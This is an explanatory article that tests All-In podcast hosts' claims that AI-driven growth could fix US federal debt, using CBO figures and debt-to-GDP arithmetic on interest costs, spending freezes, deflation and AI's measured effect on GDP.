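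AI has become much cheaper to use. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Friedberg told Williamson that startups were working on ways to cut the cost of each token a thousandfold. But cheaper tokens do little directly for household budgets, since a family that pays $20 a month for a chatbot can save at most $20 a month on it. Companies can still run up large bills by using far more tokens.

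Meanwhile, AI is making some goods more expensive. Data centers need so many memory chips that fewer are left for phones and computers, and the shortage has pushed up the prices of both.

Data centers may also be raising electricity bills. Electricity prices rose more in October than in any month since April, according to Inquisitr's *U.S. consumer prices rise 0.4%, above economists' 0.3% forecast* (2026), though the monthly figures don't show how much of the rise came from AI demand and how much from fuel costs. These pressures could ease as companies build more chip factories and power plants. For now, the AI boom is raising the price of electronics, which had been among the best examples of technology making things cheaper.

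## Can growth from AI solve the US debt problem?

In the All-In episode of 13 February 2026, according to Lobstercast's transcript, Friedberg said the CBO assumed short-term interest rates of around 3.1 percent. If they climbed closer to 5 percent, he said, interest on the existing debt would cost another $650 billion a year. The government would have to borrow that money too, which would feed the "death spiral".

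Borrowing to pay interest is sustainable if the borrower's income grows at least as fast as the debt. Someone who owes $100,000 at 5 percent and borrows all the interest will owe about $163,000 after ten years. If her income starts at $100,000 and also grows by 5 percent a year, she will still owe one year's income. If it grows by only 2 percent a year, she will owe 1.34 years' income, and that ratio will keep rising. For a government, the equivalent measure is the debt-to-GDP ratio.

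### Checking the $650 billion

The official forecast is nearly as pessimistic as Friedberg's. CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projects that interest will cost $1 trillion in 2026 and $2.1 trillion in 2036. The House Budget Committee (2026) calculated that 66 cents of every dollar the government borrows over the next ten years will go to interest.

The hosts mixed two measures of debt. Calacanis said the debt would grow from $31 trillion to $56 trillion by 2036. Those figures are for debt held by the public, which is what the government owes to outside lenders and the Federal Reserve. He then said the debt was already 120 percent of GDP and would reach 135 percent. Those percentages are for gross debt, which also includes what the government owes to its own trust funds, such as Social Security's.

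| Measure | 2026 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Debt held by the public | 101% of GDP | 120% of GDP |
| Gross debt | 123% of GDP | 136% of GDP |

Friedberg's $650 billion is about right if the higher rate applies to the whole debt. Going from 3.1 to 5 percent adds 1.9 points, and 1.9 percent of the $32 trillion held by the public is about $610 billion. But a ten-year note sold in 2024 pays the same rate until 2034. If, for example, a third of the debt were refinanced in the first year, the extra cost that year would be only about $200 billion.

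The cost would keep rising after that. *1% Higher Interest Rates Add $3.5 Trillion in Debt* (2026), by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, uses the CBO's tool to test a smaller increase of one point on all rates. It projects an interest bill of $2.7 trillion in 2036 instead of $2.1 trillion. So the damage would come more slowly than Friedberg made it sound, but by 2036 even a one-point rise would cost almost as much as he feared from a larger one.

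Friedberg also worried that rates would rise because Kevin Warsh wanted the Fed to own fewer government bonds, and the government would have to offer higher rates to find other buyers. This would mostly affect longer-term borrowing, since the Fed controls short-term rates more directly. But short-term rates have risen too. CBO (2026) expected the Fed to cut them in 2026, but the Fed raised them in September.

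### State pensions

Friedberg was increasingly worried about debts that the forecast leaves out. He said California has nearly $1 trillion in unfunded pension promises to public employees. He expected the federal government to bail out California and other states if Democrats won the midterms and then the presidency in 2028. He wanted a way for states to declare bankruptcy and renegotiate their pensions, and asked Sacks to think about it.

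If the federal government took on California's whole shortfall, its debt would rise by about 3 percent of GDP, roughly the increase the CBO already expects over two years. Doing this for one state would not be ruinous, but others would presumably want the same deal. Friedberg also expected Congress to keep paying Social Security benefits after the program's trust fund runs out in 2032. He is probably right, but the CBO's spending forecast already includes those payments.

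### How fast would the economy have to grow?

Friedberg didn't say how much growth would be enough. The following estimate is not his, but it uses the CBO's figures.

The debt grows each year by the interest on it plus the primary deficit, which is the gap between spending and revenue before interest. As a percentage of the debt, that increase is the average interest rate plus the primary deficit divided by the debt. The debt-to-GDP ratio stays level if nominal GDP grows by the same percentage. Taking inflation off both sides gives the usual condition:

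real growth = real interest rate + (primary deficit ÷ debt ratio)

In 2026 the government pays about $1.04 trillion in interest on the $30.2 trillion it owed the public when the fiscal year began, an average of 3.4 percent. With inflation at 2 percent, the real interest rate is 1.4 percent. The debt is about 100 percent of GDP, so a primary deficit of 2.6 percent of GDP adds about 2.6 percent to it each year. To keep the debt from rising relative to GDP, real growth would have to be 1.4 + 2.6 = 4 percent a year. The CBO expects 1.8 percent after 2026.

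The formula roughly reproduces the official forecast. For 2026, the CBO expected inflation of 2.7 percent, which lowers the real interest rate to 0.7 percent and the required growth to 3.3 percent. It expected growth of 2.2 percent, so by the formula the ratio should rise by about 1.1 points. The CBO forecast a rise of 1.2 points.

The required growth rate barely falls over time. By 2036 the primary deficit shrinks to 2.1 percent of GDP, but the average interest rate rises to about 4 percent, so the economy would still have to grow by about 3.8 percent. Brookings notes that the average interest rate will exceed nominal growth by 2031. After that, debt would keep rising as a share of GDP even if the government balanced its budget apart from interest.

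But 4 percent is the growth needed to stop the ratio rising right away if the primary deficit doesn't change. Slower growth could eventually stop the rise too, because a bigger economy produces more tax revenue. Suppose revenue stays at 17.8 percent of GDP and Congress doesn't spend any of the extra money. An economy about 12 percent larger than the CBO expects in 2036 would then eliminate that year's primary deficit of $971 billion. That would take about 1.1 percentage points of extra growth a year for ten years, bringing annual growth to 2.9 percent.

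That is close to what the Trump administration assumes. The Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026) put the administration's forecast at 3 percent a year, compared with the 2 percent others assume. The Peterson Foundation points out that the US hasn't sustained 3 percent growth for any significant period in the past 40 years.

### "Barring a massive increase in GDP"

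In May 2025, Friedberg argued for changing spending, "barring a massive increase in GDP". He focused mostly on mandatory spending, which continues without a yearly vote and which he put at 70 percent of the budget, according to Speak AI's transcript. Medicaid had grown from $627 billion in 2019 to $914 billion in 2024. The Republican bill would cut about $70 billion a year, which he argued would still leave the program far above its old level.

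Some of that increase was inflation, but the size of the cut is the larger problem for Friedberg. If real growth stays at 1.8 percent and the real interest rate at 1.4 percent, the government can run a primary deficit of only 0.4 percent of GDP without raising the ratio of debt to GDP. To get there, it would have to save 2.2 percent of GDP, or about $700 billion a year, which is ten times the Medicaid cut that Congress found so difficult.

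So growth matters a great deal to his argument, and he had some reasons to hope for it. He praised an article by Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, which noted that in 2017 the CBO had forecast growth of 1.8 to 2 percent for the next year. After the 2017 tax cuts, growth was 2.9 percent. This shows that the CBO can be too pessimistic, but one good year after a tax cut is weak evidence of how fast the economy will grow over the following ten years.

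Friedberg thought deregulation might do more. He said investors would fund more drugs and nuclear reactors if a company could bring a drug to market in five years instead of much longer, or build a reactor in seven years instead of thirty. This is his argument about the return on capital, applied to faster permits instead of AI, and it is plausible. But a reactor would still earn nothing during the seven years it took to build, and the government would owe interest on its debt in each of those years.

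Palihapitiya thought that growth depended on electricity and that energy projects were slow. He said a new gas plant would take four years, restarting one of three closed nuclear plants would take at least two years, and small modular reactors were at least a decade away. Solar, wind and batteries were the quickest to build, so he wanted Congress to avoid damaging them in the bill.

Calacanis put the cynical case. He said the Republicans were spending as recklessly as the Democrats and wanted to change the forecasts because their GDP had "a magical unicorn in it". Bond investors didn't believe in it either, he added. Friedberg listed tax cuts, AI and deregulation as possible sources of growth, but admitted that nobody knew how much they would add.

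### Freeze spending, or stop worrying?

By February 2026, Sacks thought the CBO's forecast of 2.2 percent growth was strange. He called it "very low" and still saw faster growth as the way out of the debt problem. Ideally, he would also freeze federal spending until it fell from about 23 percent of GDP to 20 percent. Revenue is usually around 17 percent of GDP, so the deficit would be about 3 percent, the target set by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

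That target would be low enough to keep the debt from growing faster than the economy. A deficit of 3 percent of GDP makes a debt of 100 percent of GDP grow by 3 percent a year, and the CBO expects the economy to grow faster than that in dollar terms. With nominal growth of 3.8 percent, the freeze would have to last a little over four years to reach the target. With real growth of 5 percent and inflation of 2 percent, it would have to last a little over two years.

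A freeze on total spending would force cuts to almost everything except Social Security, Medicare and interest, though Sacks said "we're not even talking about cuts". The CBO expects those three to cost about $250 billion more in 2027 than in 2026. If Congress let them grow under a freeze, it would have to cut that much from other programs in the first year, which is a quarter of what it spends on nondefense programs through annual votes. It would have to cut more the next year.

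Sacks also credited the administration with cutting more than 300,000 federal jobs. Friedberg agreed, and said people who move to private companies become productive and help the economy grow. Some will, if they find better work. But if each job cost $150,000 a year in pay and benefits, the cuts would save $45 billion a year, or about 2 percent of the deficit.

Palihapitiya was much less concerned about the ratio. He showed a chart covering about 300 years of debt in the largest economies, and said the ratios had generally risen together. He argued that if every country's debt reached 200 or 300 percent of GDP, little would change between them. He expected this to happen because governments were "addicted to spending".

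He has a point about exchange rates and relative safety, since investors have to put their money somewhere. But Americans pay the interest on American debt out of their own income, no matter how much Japan owes. At an average rate of 4 percent, a debt of 300 percent of GDP would cost 12 percent of GDP a year, about two-thirds of current federal revenue. Palihapitiya also mentioned 600 percent, at which interest would exceed federal revenue. A country can sustain such ratios only if interest rates stay very low or lenders keep lending it the money to pay the interest.

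His advice to listeners was also more cautious than his theory. He told them to own gold and other durable assets because he expected currencies to lose much of their value. That would shrink the real value of government debt, but anyone holding dollars would lose money in real terms.

### What falling prices would do to the debt

Friedberg hopes AI will make most things cheaper, but falling prices could make the debt harder to carry. This reasoning is not his. Suppose output doubles over ten years and all prices halve, as in his illustration about the cost of everything. Nominal GDP doesn't change, so the existing debt remains the same share of GDP.

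If the primary deficit stays at 2.6 percent of GDP, federal debt would rise from 100 to 126 percent of GDP in ten years even if the interest rate were zero. If the average interest rate stayed at 3.4 percent, debt would reach about 170 percent. The actual result would probably be in between, because the average rate would fall as the government refinanced its debt. Either way, debt would be higher after this extraordinary boom than the 120 percent of GDP in the CBO's ordinary forecast.

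Milder deflation would also make the debt harder to stabilize. Lenders who expected inflation of 2 percent accepted an average rate of 3.4 percent, for a real return of 1.4 percent. If prices instead fall by 1 percent a year, the real interest rate on that debt is 4.4 percent. With the primary deficit included, the economy would need real growth of 7 percent to keep the debt ratio stable. The required growth would fall as old bonds matured and new lenders accepted lower rates, but rates can't go much below zero, so faster deflation would remain a problem.

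The government could also benefit from cheaper goods. If it bought the same medicines and fighter jets at half the price, it would spend less while collecting the same amount in tax. But much of its spending goes to benefits and salaries, and Social Security checks don't shrink when prices fall. Friedberg's original complaint about Congress also applies here, because Congress would have to resist spending the savings on something else.

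The best reply is that the Fed's 2 percent inflation target should prevent general deflation. Prices rise 2 percent on average if half of what people buy gets 4 percent cheaper each year and the other half gets 8 percent more expensive. AI can then make many goods cheaper while nominal GDP grows and the debt-to-GDP ratio falls. That makes Friedberg's two hopes compatible, as long as by "cheaper" he means cheaper relative to people's pay.

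The economists Daniele Caratelli and Basil Halperin argued for a different policy in *Optimal Monetary Policy under Menu Costs* (2023). When one industry becomes more productive, they wrote, the central bank should let that industry's prices fall without pushing other prices up to compensate. Changing prices is costly, and fewer companies would have to do it under this policy. Workers would gain through lower prices at roughly steady wages, much as Friedberg imagines. But a government with a large debt would lose the growth in dollar incomes that makes the debt easier to pay.

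### What AI might add to the budget

The CBO's forecast does account for AI, though Sacks's criticism might suggest otherwise. Lawder and Cowan reported that it includes a boost from AI of about 0.1 percentage points of growth a year. After ten years, that would make the economy about 1 percent, or $470 billion, larger. If the government collected the forecast share of GDP in taxes, the extra output would bring in about $83 billion, compared with a forecast deficit of $3.1 trillion in 2036.

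A larger boost could make a big difference to the debt in the long run. The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025) described an earlier CBO scenario in which AI makes productivity grow 0.5 points a year faster than expected, and debt levels off at 113 percent of GDP instead of reaching 156 percent by 2055. This is probably the best support for Sacks's view. But the benefit builds up over 30 years, and the scenario predates the 2025 tax and spending act, which the CBO says added $4.7 trillion to projected deficits over ten years.

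Faster growth may also bring higher interest rates. Fortune (2026) reported a warning from Brookings economists that heavy investment in chips and data centers could raise borrowing costs for everyone, including the government. In the formula, a one-point rise in the real interest rate cancels an extra point of growth. The government would still gain for a while, since growth raises revenue immediately and higher rates affect old debt only when it is refinanced.

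The tax system is another problem, because it relies heavily on people having jobs. Income and payroll taxes bring in more than 80 percent of federal revenue. On the CBO's figures for 2026, payroll taxes come to about 14 cents for each dollar of wages, and workers pay income tax on top of that. Corporate taxes come to about 12 cents for each dollar of domestic profit. Shareholders also pay some tax on their gains, but if AI moves income from wages to profits, the economy could grow faster than tax revenue.

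In the Brookings economists' disruptive scenarios, about 6 million fewer people would be working by 2036, and the loss would probably be permanent. More people would need food assistance and disability benefits as a result. In February, Calacanis had described nearly the opposite, saying the fiscal problems would be solved if more people joined the workforce. He suggested that higher wages might attract them, and predicted that Trump might raise the minimum wage. Sacks replied that raising it would put some people out of work and encourage automation.

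Doug Elmendorf, a former head of the CBO, and the economists Karen Dynan and Louise Sheiner have examined scenarios ranging from broad productivity gains to major, permanent job losses. Elmendorf told The Center Square that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with how AI could affect taxes and spending. Riedl (2026) argued in *Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget* that Congress couldn't just hope for AI to fix the deficit.

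### The 5 percent prediction

Sacks recalled in February that all the hosts had predicted growth of 5 percent or more for 2026. If that included Friedberg, he expected the economy to grow fast enough to lower the debt ratio that year, though one year of such growth wouldn't end the death spiral he describes.

As evidence, Sacks cited growth of over 4 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and, on a preliminary figure, over 5 percent in the fourth. These are annual rates, which show how much the economy would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year. The House Budget Committee, which also thought the CBO was too cautious, gave an average of only 2.5 percent for the first three quarters, so the first two must have averaged less than 2 percent. By the time of the episode, the Atlanta Fed's running estimate for the fourth quarter was 3.7 percent, and the committee expected growth for the whole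 year to be close to 3 percent.

By November 2026, the AI boom had added much less to US GDP than the hosts' prediction suggests. Jason Furman, President Obama's former chief economist, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that data center construction had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent. Most of the money goes to imported equipment, which doesn't count as American output. He put the total at about 0.6 percent after including the extra spending encouraged by the stock market boom.

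These are one-time increases in the size of the economy, but stabilizing the debt ratio would take about 2.2 points of extra growth every year. At the current tax share, 0.6 percent of GDP brings in around $34 billion in revenue, less than 2 percent of the 2026 deficit. Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". Friedberg's case depends on those gains, because the boost from building data centers will fade when companies stop building so many.
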